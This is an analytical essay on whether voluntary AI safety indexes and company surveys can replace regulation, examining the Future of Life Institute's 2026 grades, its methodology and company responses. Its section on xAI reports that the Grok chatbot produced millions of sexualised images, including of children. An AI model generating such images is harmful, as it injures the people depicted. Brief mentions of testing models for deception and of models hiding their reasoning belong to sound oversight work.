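# Can voluntary AI safety indexes and company surveys replace regulation? The evidence on corporate behaviour

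## How public grading could change a company, and how to tell whether it did

A safety index is a published set of scores that compares companies on their safety practices. Its publisher has no power to compel the companies to act. Each scored item, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy or lets outsiders test a product before release, is called an indicator. Companies keep much of the relevant information private, so graders often add a company survey, which firms may answer or ignore. Silence or a refusal counts as non-response. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, the non-profit collects the evidence and a panel of outside experts gives letter grades to nine AI companies.

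Self-regulation means rules that an industry or company sets and polices for itself, whereas an index grades such rules from outside. In AI, the main example of self-regulation is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unless a law requires otherwise, a company can ignore an index or rewrite its own framework, so the question of whether voluntary arrangements could replace regulation applies to both.

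Regulation adds compulsion, verification, sanctions and coverage. A government can demand an answer, send someone to check it, punish a false one, and do all this to every firm in its jurisdiction, including those that would rather not take part. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, stress the compulsion: journalists, consumer groups and competitors all dig for information, but only a government can force companies to hand it over, in a common format and on a common date. American financial reporting has the rest as well. Listed companies report to detailed rules, independent auditors check the figures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the law. (Enron and WorldCom manipulated their earnings under that system anyway, so compulsion doesn't guarantee honesty.)

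Some laws resemble public grading because they require a company only to make information public. Under these disclosure laws, the company decides for itself whether, when and how to change its conduct, much as it does after a bad grade. A safety standard, by contrast, specifies what the company has to change.

### From a score to less harm

The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it aims to create "reputational pressure" in the other direction by making companies' practices visible and comparable. For this to work, someone has to measure a practice and publish the score, and an audience has to notice the score and respond in a way that affects the company. The company then has to respond by changing in a way that reduces harm.

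Fung and colleagues describe a similar chain, which they call the action cycle, and apply it to eight American disclosure laws. In their version, managers have to notice the audience's action and trace it to the right cause before the company responds. A cereal maker whose sugary brands lose sales may blame a competitor's advertising when shoppers actually want healthier food.

Several audiences could do the pushing, and their tools differ a lot:

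- Customers can buy elsewhere or, if they are large organisations, write safety conditions into the contract.
- Investors can sell their shares, ask a higher price for capital, or raise the matter with the board.
- Staff can protest or resign, and recruits can turn down an offer. This ought to matter to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, if they depend on researchers who are hard to replace.
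- Journalists have little direct hold on a company, but they carry the grade to everybody else.
- Legislators can turn an indicator into a legal duty. Sometimes the prospect may be enough.
- Rival firms can advertise a better grade, or quietly copy the practice that earned it.

Public grading can also help employees who already want change. Fung and colleagues point out that environmental, safety and financial officers can use required disclosure to win support for improvements they had long advocated without success. This may be one of the more plausible ways for an index to influence AI developers, since a safety team presumably wants much of what the index scores and can cite a poor grade when arguing for it to management.

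A company can also change before anyone acts, because managers who care about reputation try to guess the reaction in advance. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures on their releases.

### Where the chain breaks

Public disclosure of hospital errors ran into several problems at once. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine put deaths from medical errors at between 44,000 and 98,000 a year and recommended public disclosure. According to Fung and colleagues, state disclosure laws had achieved little five years later. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad result takes investigation and expert judgement. Few people witness an error, so disclosure is hard to enforce. And most patients ignored the report cards that did exist and kept choosing hospitals on the advice of their doctors, families and friends.

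In other cases, the audience understands the information but can't use it. Labels on hazardous substances at work have had little impact, partly because many workers have few other jobs to go to and little say over conditions. Buyers who want the strongest AI model are in a somewhat similar position, because they have only a handful of sellers to choose from. Sometimes the company understands the message but can't act on it soon. A car maker with a three- to four-year design cycle, for example, cannot quickly fix a model that rolls over too easily. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) concludes that information has to become part of the everyday decisions of both those who read it and those who release it. That is hard to achieve with a report that comes out twice a year.

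The final link, from a changed company to less harm, can fail even when grading appears to have worked. When American factories had to report their toxic releases, journalists treated pounds of chemicals as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". This gave managers a reason to cut total pounds, regardless of how toxic each chemical was or how many people were exposed to it. Fung and colleagues therefore say that a disclosure law has effects if it changes what people do, but is effective only if those changes significantly advance its purpose.

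### Four levels of change

A company that responds to a grade may change its disclosure, its written policy, its actual practice, or the outcomes of that practice, meaning the harm people suffer. Studies of grading therefore need to identify which of these changed.

A company can publish or improve its whistleblowing policy without changing how it treats employees who use it. Publishing a policy it already had is only disclosure, and neither that nor a better text helps much if employees still expect trouble when they use the policy. The Future of Life Institute's index has separate indicators for the policy's publication, its quality and the company's track record. The 2026 edition describes Meta's policy as reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. An index can hardly score the outcome, which is whether better protection for whistleblowers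 prevents a dangerous release.

Some levels are also easier for a company to change than others. Posting a document takes little effort, while delaying a product may lose the company its lead. Grading would therefore probably change disclosure first and practice last, so new openness is weak evidence that a company has become safer.

### Did the grading cause the change?

Attribution means showing that the grading, rather than a law, an incident or something else, caused a change. It helps to check the timing of the change, compare the company with firms that nobody rated, read the company's own account, and look for other explanations.

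Timing is the simplest test of whether grading changed a company's behaviour. The change should come after the company learned it would be graded, which may be well before the first grades appear. Timing alone proves little, because other events around the same time could also have caused the change. The evidence is more convincing if the company changed the graded items and left similar ungraded ones alone.

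Restaurant hygiene shows why a comparison group matters, and how a bad one misleads. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades that restaurants display in their windows. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard. That is a change in practice, at least as inspectors recorded it. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported a change in outcomes too: a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Their reasoning started from a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

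*effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)*

Each term is an average of the logarithm of hospital admissions, so a small result is roughly a percentage change. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that were happening across the state anyway. Jin and Leslie also used admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food as a further control. The method works only if admissions in Los Angeles and the comparison area would have followed parallel trends without the grades.

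*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found no evidence that restaurant grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles. The original study used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a severe salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. In a placebo test, they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, and found practically the same "effect". The original model also assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but not inside it. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the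 rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of California, but concede that the fall is insignificant against the rest of Southern California. The critics' argument seems stronger, since the neighbouring counties went through the same outbreak. Still, Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the separate findings that inspection scores rose and that diners responded to the grades. The evidence that grading changed practice is therefore decent, but the claim that it reduced illness is unproven. The illness figure had come up in 61 per cent of the debates over adopting restaurant grades that Ho and colleagues identified.

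Comparison groups can also understate a rating's effect, because unrated firms may improve in response to it too. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that ratings influenced unrated firms' pollution in heavily regulated industries, as Chicago Booth Review (2015) reported. One remedy is to study what happens when a rating agency expands its coverage for its own reasons, as *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) did with environmental ratings. This is harder in AI, because an index that already covers most frontier developers leaves few comparable companies outside it. The best available comparison may then be between graded and ungraded practices within the same company.

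A company's own account can help when it names the grade, the policy the company changed in response, and the date. It needs some discounting, since a firm may want to flatter a grader or deny that outsiders influence it. The grader's account needs more discounting. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). He may well be right, but he is describing the success of his own project, and discussions are not yet a change at any of the four levels.

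In 2026, the hardest part of telling whether an index changed an AI company's behaviour is ruling out other explanations. The Future of Life Institute maps its indicators onto the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and onto state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also notes that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company that improved its framework then could have been responding to the index, to the law, or to both. We can credit the index mainly where a company did something that no law was about to require, or did it well before the deadline.

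### Reactivity

People and organisations change their behaviour when someone measures them. Sociologists call this reactivity. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) studied it in American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News ranks, and described two ways it happens. A ranking can be self-fulfilling, because applicants and others treat a small difference in position as a real difference between schools, and make it real by acting on it. A ranking also puts very different schools on a single scale, so administrators attend to whatever changes the number.

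Some of the resulting changes improved only the reported figures. U.S. News and the American Bar Association eventually tightened the rules for reporting graduates' employment, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm, but this did not end the gaming. In an interview about *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), his later book with Espeland, Sauder called it "a continual game" in which schools find a new way round each better measure.

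A safety index is meant to change how companies behave, but companies may respond by raising their scores without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute lists steps each company could take to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these would improve safety, such as giving someone other than the chief executive the authority to halt a release. But where a document is enough to satisfy an indicator, companies will tend to produce documents. Factories did something similar when they changed their estimating techniques and reported less pollution without emitting less. How much this matters depends on how directly the indicator measures the hazard.

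### The case for voluntary grading, and the case against

An index can be produced and revised at a pace legislatures rarely match. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, published its grades in July, and in the same edition added indicators for military use and for companies' handling of safety incidents. Expert reviewers can also judge matters that are hard to write into a statute, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than people. That judgement isn't neutral, and Axios noted that several panel members share the institute's serious worries about AI. An index can also cover companies in different countries without a treaty, and this one grades American, Chinese and European companies on the same scale.

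But companies choose whether to take part. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which made restaurant grade cards voluntary in 2011. Only 58 per cent of subsequent inspections led to a posted grade. In general, restaurants with worse results disclosed less often. Among those that had earned an A, however, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones, which Bederson and colleagues interpreted partly as a signal that they were confident enough not to advertise their grade. So when four of the nine AI companies did not return the institute's 2026 survey, that was grounds for suspicion but not proof of poor practice, and a voluntary system provides no way to check.

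The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that when companies do answer, it cannot independently verify what they say and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

A bad grade has few consequences for a company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The index's reviewers criticised them for it, but the four companies still hold the top four places.

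Part of publicity's good record in other industries is weaker than it looks. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review in the California Law Review, found that even compulsory disclosure often fails to change behaviour, and that it shows most promise when it works through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or market pressure. Sharkey and Bromley advise treating ratings and regulation as complements. The successes that Fung and colleagues describe all rest on government mandates. In Los Angeles, for example, restaurant scores came from county inspectors, who made about 75,000 inspections in 2003, and not from the restaurants themselves. Tegmark has complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants", The American Bazaar reported. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, does not treat its index as a substitute for law, and in February 2026 it launched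 a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation at federal and state level.

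## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, one in late 2024, two in 2025 and the latest in July 2026. It aims for two a year, and the previous winter edition came out on 2 December, so the next is probably due around the end of 2026. News reports usually give the overall grades and which companies rose or fell. To judge whether a grade changed because the company did, we need to know how the institute sets it.

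### From evidence to a letter

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose companies from a public leaderboard of AI models as of 11 April. It also considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The regional rule may explain why it added Mistral, a French developer. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research.

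Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it was public: safety frameworks, research papers, benchmark results, press reports, and system cards, which are the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A company survey filled some of the gaps. The domains, with the letters of three companies discussed below, were:

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
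|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, bug bounties | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies, measures, treats and governs risk | B- | C- | D |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems as capable as people or more so | D+ | F | F |
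| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing | B | D+ | F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, incident reporting, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ | D+ | D |

Seven outside experts, all volunteers, read the evidence and used a written scale to give each company a letter grade in each domain they were assigned. In Risk Assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much each one matters. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score.

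Nobody grades the 37 indicators individually. They serve more as headings for the evidence. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so an outsider can see that a company's domain grade changed but not which practice changed it. This makes it much harder to show what the index rewards.

Anthropic's grade shows how the arithmetic works. On the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0, its six letters give:

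*(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55*

Averaging Anthropic's domain letter grades gives a lower score than the published 2.66, because the institute averages the underlying domain scores, which the letters appear to round down. The same calculation comes out below the published score for all nine companies, as rounding down would produce. A company seems to receive the highest letter whose value it has fully reached. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it earned a C+. xAI's 0.65 is an F, though it is only 0.05 short of a D-. The institute isn't entirely consistent, because its scorecard gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C while the accompanying text calls it a C+.

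Weighting the six domains equally also affects the overall grades. The four indicators in Existential Safety together count for as much as the ten in Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, one existential-safety indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score and one information-sharing indicator 1/60. Since no company scored above a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain lowers every company's overall score. Anthropic's grades in the other five domains average 2.8, a B-. The institute says it includes the domain because the main governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential-risk strategy. That choice is defensible if you think losing control of AI is among the largest risks, but someone who doubts this would reach noticeably different grades from the same evidence.

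Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their highest grade in Information Sharing. This fits the earlier expectation that disclosure is easiest for companies to improve, but a single edition of the index can't show which practice improved first.

### What changed between the last two editions

The Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions are the easiest pair to compare. Of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition, 35 carried over from Winter 2025, and the panel stayed largely the same, though Robert Trager of Oxford University joined it. A trend across all four editions would be harder to interpret, partly because the number of companies assessed grew from six in the first edition to eight in Winter 2025 and nine in Summer 2026.

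Letter grades don't show exactly how far a score moved, so the last column below gives the range of possible changes. This assumes that the winter edition rounded down in the same way.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score | Change in score that the letters allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | -0.03 to +0.36 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | -0.41 to -0.02 |
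| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | -0.28 to +0.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | +0.03 to +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | -0.41 to -0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | -0.12 to +0.17 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | -0.64 to -0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | -0.82 to -0.53 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | n/a |

Because of rounding, OpenAI's apparent decline could be as small as 0.02 points. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to be explained by rounding.

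Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades in the later one and only one improved. Changes to the index may explain some of this. Both new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in Current Harms, and according to the institute, documented harms lowered the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks. A company could therefore have behaved as before and still lost marks, because the reviewers now had a fuller record of what it had done.

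### Did the index move Meta?

Meta rose from sixth place in the winter edition to fourth in July, but it would have come fourth even if its score had not changed. In the winter edition, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had a D. The other three companies then fell below 1.0, the lowest score that earns a D. Meta's own grade rose from D to D+, which represents a gain of between 0.03 and 0.32 points.

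Meta did make real changes. On 7 April 2026 it published a new safety framework covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. The framework sorts models into three risk levels and describes how Meta identifies the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It ties the level to the model's results on specific tests for some cyber risks, but the reviewers criticised it for giving no such thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

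Meta also published a detailed safety report on Muse Spark, its flagship model. Meta judged the model's chemical and biological risk to be "high" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Several outside firms tested the model or advised on the tests, including Apollo Research, which looked for deception and loss of control. Meta completed the external tests before using the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI completed its external tests only after broad internal use. Of the four levels of change, Meta clearly improved on disclosure and written policy, and the outside testing suggests some improvement in practice too.

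Judging by the evidence the institute gave to reviewers, Meta's wider bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, can't explain much of the company's rise. The evidence describes a programme that began in 2023, covers only privacy and security problems such as extracting training data, and has not been updated since Muse Spark came out. The institute nevertheless lists among Meta's progress that its bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors".

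The framework appeared four months after the winter edition, so the index may deserve some credit for the rest. But there are at least three other explanations.

One possible explanation is California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework that sets out risk thresholds and safeguards. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played. Meta produced documents much like these. The institute found no sign that Meta had run controlled trials of whether Muse Spark helps people cause harm, or that it publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or a specification of how its models should behave. The index's criteria include all three, which go beyond California's requirements. If the index had been the main influence, we might expect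 at least one of these practices to have changed as well.

A second explanation is new management. Reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle.

The third is that Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had released the weights of its earlier Llama models, so anyone could download them and remove the safeguards. Protection against such tampering is one of the index's indicators, so Meta may have gained marks for a decision it could have made for purely commercial reasons.

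The law and the change of leadership explain more of what Meta did than the index does. The index could still have contributed, but the institute doesn't claim that it did in its published findings on Meta, and Axios's report on the edition contains no statement from Meta or xAI about their grades.

### Why xAI fell

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost at least 0.35 points. The obvious suspect is what its chatbot Grok did in January 2026. Over one 24-hour period, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X, according to Bloomberg figures that the institute gave its reviewers. Researchers estimated that it made some three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. On 4 January the company blamed the users. On 15 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real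 people into revealing clothing. The Guardian then reported that Grok's standalone app still allowed it.

The benchmark results suggest that this affair mattered a great deal to the grade. Google DeepMind received a C in Current Harms and xAI an F, yet their models did about equally well on the four sets of safety tests in that domain:

| Safety tests | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
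| HELM AIR (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |

The gap between a C and an F must therefore come from the other five indicators and how reviewers weighted them. The image scandal is the most likely reason, since it is the failing reviewers singled out in this domain.

The incidents indicator was new in this edition, and this change in measurement may explain much of xAI's fall, but I doubt it explains all of it. In the winter edition, the institute had already reported that Current Harms scores were considerably down, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. Reviewers were evidently taking incidents into account before they had a separate indicator.

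The scandal cannot easily explain the whole fall either. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so Current Harms would have had to drop by 2.1 points to lower the overall score by 0.35 on its own. A drop that large would have been possible only if xAI had a C or better in the domain in December.

xAI's record was weak in other areas too. It did not return the 2026 survey, and participation is one of the 37 indicators. Its system card for Grok 4.1 assigned the model no risk level and included no tests of whether it could automate AI research. Its bug bounty explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. Reviewers complained that its framework names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. The framework dates from 20 August 2025, before the winter edition appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's remark that xAI was among the companies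 updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

xAI's record counts against the index having influence. After receiving a D in December 2025, the company produced no new framework in the next six months and, for the first time, did not answer the survey. Its one clear change, restricting image editing, came in mid-January, when the scandal was already in the press and almost six months before the institute published its grade for the episode. Publicity may well have moved xAI, but that publicity can't have come from the index.

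### What the graders could not check

The institute's dependence on companies' own reports has practical consequences. One indicator covers whether independent experts have verified a company's internal tests for dangerous capabilities and judged whether the company interpreted them properly. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Some companies let outsiders run their own tests, which is valuable but doesn't show that the company's results are right. The evidence that those outsiders are independent can also come from the company itself. Google DeepMind, for instance, pays its external testers, and the reviewers had to decide how far to believe its statement that it has measures to ensure payment doesn't depend on the testers' conclusions.

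The institute admits that it has trouble telling bad practice from bad transparency because companies control what they disclose. A company that never describes its excellent procedures would look much like one with none. The index leaves out some matters for this reason, including how well companies protect their model weights from theft, which could be among their most important safeguards.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies received an F for governance. Failing companies that disclose little is a reasonable way to encourage disclosure, but it makes the F ambiguous evidence of how these companies treat their staff.

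The institute says the Current Harms domain covers demonstrated outcomes, but much of it consists of benchmarks, and one reviewer said it was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that the domain probably understates the total harm, because harms such as psychosis associated with chatbots are hard to count or to trace to a particular product.

Meta's D- in this domain shows that a grade can rest on little evidence. Muse Spark had no results on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so the grade depended on the other five indicators. One reviewer cited a New Mexico jury's $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Meta had tried to keep any mention of AI chatbots out of the trial. The state's allegations about sexual and romantic chatbots for minors are clearly relevant to AI safety,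 but it is less clear how much a verdict on Meta's platforms in general should affect a grade for its AI.

### The panel and the institute's own campaigns

The main criticism of the panel is that it leans towards people who are worried about AI. Axios pointed out that Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj have such worries. Another panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. None of this makes their judgements wrong, and people on a safety panel can be expected to worry about safety. But a panel with a wider range of views might have graded more generously, particularly on existential risk.

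The institute is also an advocate, and its causes appear in the index. In October 2025 it launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists the statement among its own projects. Whether a company has endorsed it is one of the 37 indicators the institute asks its reviewers to consider.

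If the indicators within the domain are weighted equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That is a small difference, but Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B- and xAI was 0.05 short of a D-, so signing could in principle have changed either company's letter grade.

Another indicator covers companies' lobbying on AI safety laws, and reviewers marked OpenAI down partly for opposing SB 53. The institute itself campaigns for AI regulation. Someone who thinks a bill is badly written would see opposing it as good policy work and want the mark reversed. I think lobbying belongs in the index, because it is useful to know when a company praises safety rules in public and fights them in private. But the institute could make the grade more credible by assessing a company's candour about its position separately from whether the institute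 shares that position.

The institute has partial answers to these criticisms. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they grade against absolute standards. It publishes the evidence they saw, so sceptics can grade the companies themselves. It concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent.

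The institute doesn't publish how much the reviewers disagreed, though it could release the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone. A C from seven reviewers who all gave a C is more informative than a C from a panel split between A and F. Because there are so few reviewers, and not all of them grade every domain, one reviewer's change of mind could move a company to a different grade.

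A uniformly strict panel distorts companies' grades more than their ranking, because it can grade every company too low and still put them in the right order. The ranking is at risk only where the panel's views affect some companies more than others. Mistral argues that this has happened to it.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last, with a score of 0.33. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral releases the weights of its models, so the businesses using them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argues that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and that open models are a check on this because anyone can examine them.

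This is partly right. The indicator on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) favours companies that keep their weights private, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Benchmarks test the model as Mistral releases it, without any controls a bank or hospital adds afterwards. The indicators for outside testing reward formal arrangements with evaluators and may undervalue the scrutiny that anyone can give an open model without permission. However, the indicator for user privacy favours open developers, because customers can run the models on their own machines.

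But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's grade. Z.ai, a Chinese company that also releases the weights of its frontier model, scored 0.88, above xAI, which keeps its frontier weights private. On HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark that tests whether models refuse requests that regulations or company policies prohibit, Z.ai's model scored 0.94, the best of the eight companies with results, and Mistral's scored 0.40, the worst. A company that releases its weights can evidently still ship a model with strong safeguards, even if a determined user can later remove them.

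The institute recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety, and improve its benchmark results. Mistral could do all of this and still release its models' weights. It has also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, whose signatories agree to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Mistral had not published its own framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

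## The Institute's company survey and the companies that declined it

Mistral also left the institute's survey unanswered, and so did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI. The Future of Life Institute had emailed it on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. The survey has four parts:

- Whistleblowing (16 questions): who can report a concern, to whom, and what protects them from retaliation.
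- External testing before release (6 questions): who tested the company's best model, how independent they are, what access they had and what they may publish.
- Internal deployment (3 questions): what testing and safeguards the company requires before its own staff use a model widely.
- Safety practices, frameworks and teams (9 questions): emergency plans, notifying the authorities, and plans for keeping very capable AI under control.

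The survey questions add up to 34, although the institute gives the total as 35 elsewhere. Most are multiple choice, with space for comments, and companies can skip any question. The institute publishes the answers in full after grading and asks companies to leave out anything confidential, so it learns only what they are willing to make public.

### What the answers revealed

The institute asked whether companies have a written policy of telling outside authorities when tests show that a model is too dangerous to release under the company's own framework. OpenAI chose "no policy". Google DeepMind cited a weaker commitment in its framework, which says it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety.

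OpenAI's answers also showed limits to its whistleblowing protection. It ticked every listed group that a policy might protect except former employees, and every listed concern that staff might report except misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or other outsiders.

In 2026 the institute refined its questions about companies' ties to their outside testers. OpenAI named three testers with no financial ties to it: the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties, which suggests that it pays them. OpenAI also disclosed that it makes the final decision on which of the testers' findings appear in its system cards. Google DeepMind does the same for its own.

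The institute had found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring AI used inside the company. Z.ai told the institute that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and looks for abnormal behaviour. It had commissioned no independent testing before release. It also claimed to have an internal plan for keeping human-level AI controllable, which it had not published because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were uncertain.

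The institute also asked whether companies supported three principles for keeping a model's written reasoning readable and honest. OpenAI endorsed one, that developers should be careful about training that could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It did not tick the other two, which call for reasoning that people can understand and for disclosure of how training shapes it. Outsiders can ask OpenAI why it left those two unticked, although doing so is not the same as rejecting them.

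### Who answered

| Company | Summer 2026 | Earlier response confirmed by the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered | – |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Yes, in 2025 |
| Meta | Answered | – |
| OpenAI | Answered | – |
| Z.ai | Answered | Yes, in 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No response | – |
| DeepSeek | No response | – |
| Mistral | No response | Not in earlier editions |
| xAI | No response | Yes, including Winter 2025 |

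The 2025 entries for Google DeepMind and Z.ai are inferred from their 2026 answers to the first whistleblowing question, in which both said that nothing had changed since the previous year.

The Future of Life Institute has made two statements about survey participation that seem to conflict. In December 2025 it announced that five companies had taken part "for the first time". In July 2026 it said that xAI had failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. If xAI had answered before Winter 2025, it was not a new participant then. The statements are consistent if the December announcement meant that the number of participants had reached five for the first time.

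At least one company also joined in 2026, because xAI was among the five respondents in the winter and then dropped out, yet the total was five again. The newcomer was probably Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, since the other two respondents had referred to their answers from the previous year.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey initially drew little or no interest, and that the response of more than half the companies "shows that they care". Participation has evidently grown since the start, but the number of respondents stayed at five in the last two editions, out of eight companies in the winter and nine in the summer.

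None of the four companies that did not respond to the survey appears to have given a public reason. Tegmark said of Mistral that "we reached out many, many times", according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. When AFP asked Mistral for comment, the company repeated its objection to the grading but did not say that this was why it had not responded. xAI received a poor grade in December, faced the Grok image scandal in January and was taken over by SpaceX in February. Any of these could have contributed to its silence, though there is no evidence for this.

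Companies that took part sometimes avoided explaining themselves too. The institute asked those with a private whistleblowing policy why they kept it private. Meta replied that its staff can read the policy and that its public code of conduct summarises it, but gave no reason for keeping the policy private.

### What refusing costs

Taking part in the survey is an Information Sharing indicator, just like endorsing the superintelligence statement. With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on it would therefore add the same small amount:

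*4.0 × 1/10 × 1/6 ≈ 0.07 points*

Adding this to the published scores would put Alibaba Cloud at 0.94, DeepSeek at 0.54 and Mistral at 0.40, with no change in their letter grades. xAI would rise from 0.65 to 0.72, just enough to turn its F into a D-. So the direct effect of refusing on a company's score is tiny, and it changes the grade only of a company just below a grade boundary.

The indirect cost can be larger. To assess whistleblowing policies, the institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gave zero wherever it had no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy, yet it averaged 5.6 on the strength of its survey answers. Policy quality is one of four indicators in Governance & Accountability. If reviewers turned the ten-point score into grade points proportionally, its contribution to the overall score would be:

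*(5.6 ÷ 10) × 4.0 × 1/4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.09 points*

That is more than the credit for taking part, though Google DeepMind would presumably keep some of it without the survey, because Google's public code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Survey answers also feed into indicators on external testing, internal monitoring and incident reporting. A company with good but unpublished practices in several of these areas could lose a few tenths of a point, roughly one step on the letter scale, by not answering.

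A company that declines the survey loses less if it has answered before. The institute reused xAI's Winter 2025 answers, which earned xAI 1.0 for whistleblowing. Google DeepMind's score presumably also rests on earlier answers, since the company reported no changes in 2026.

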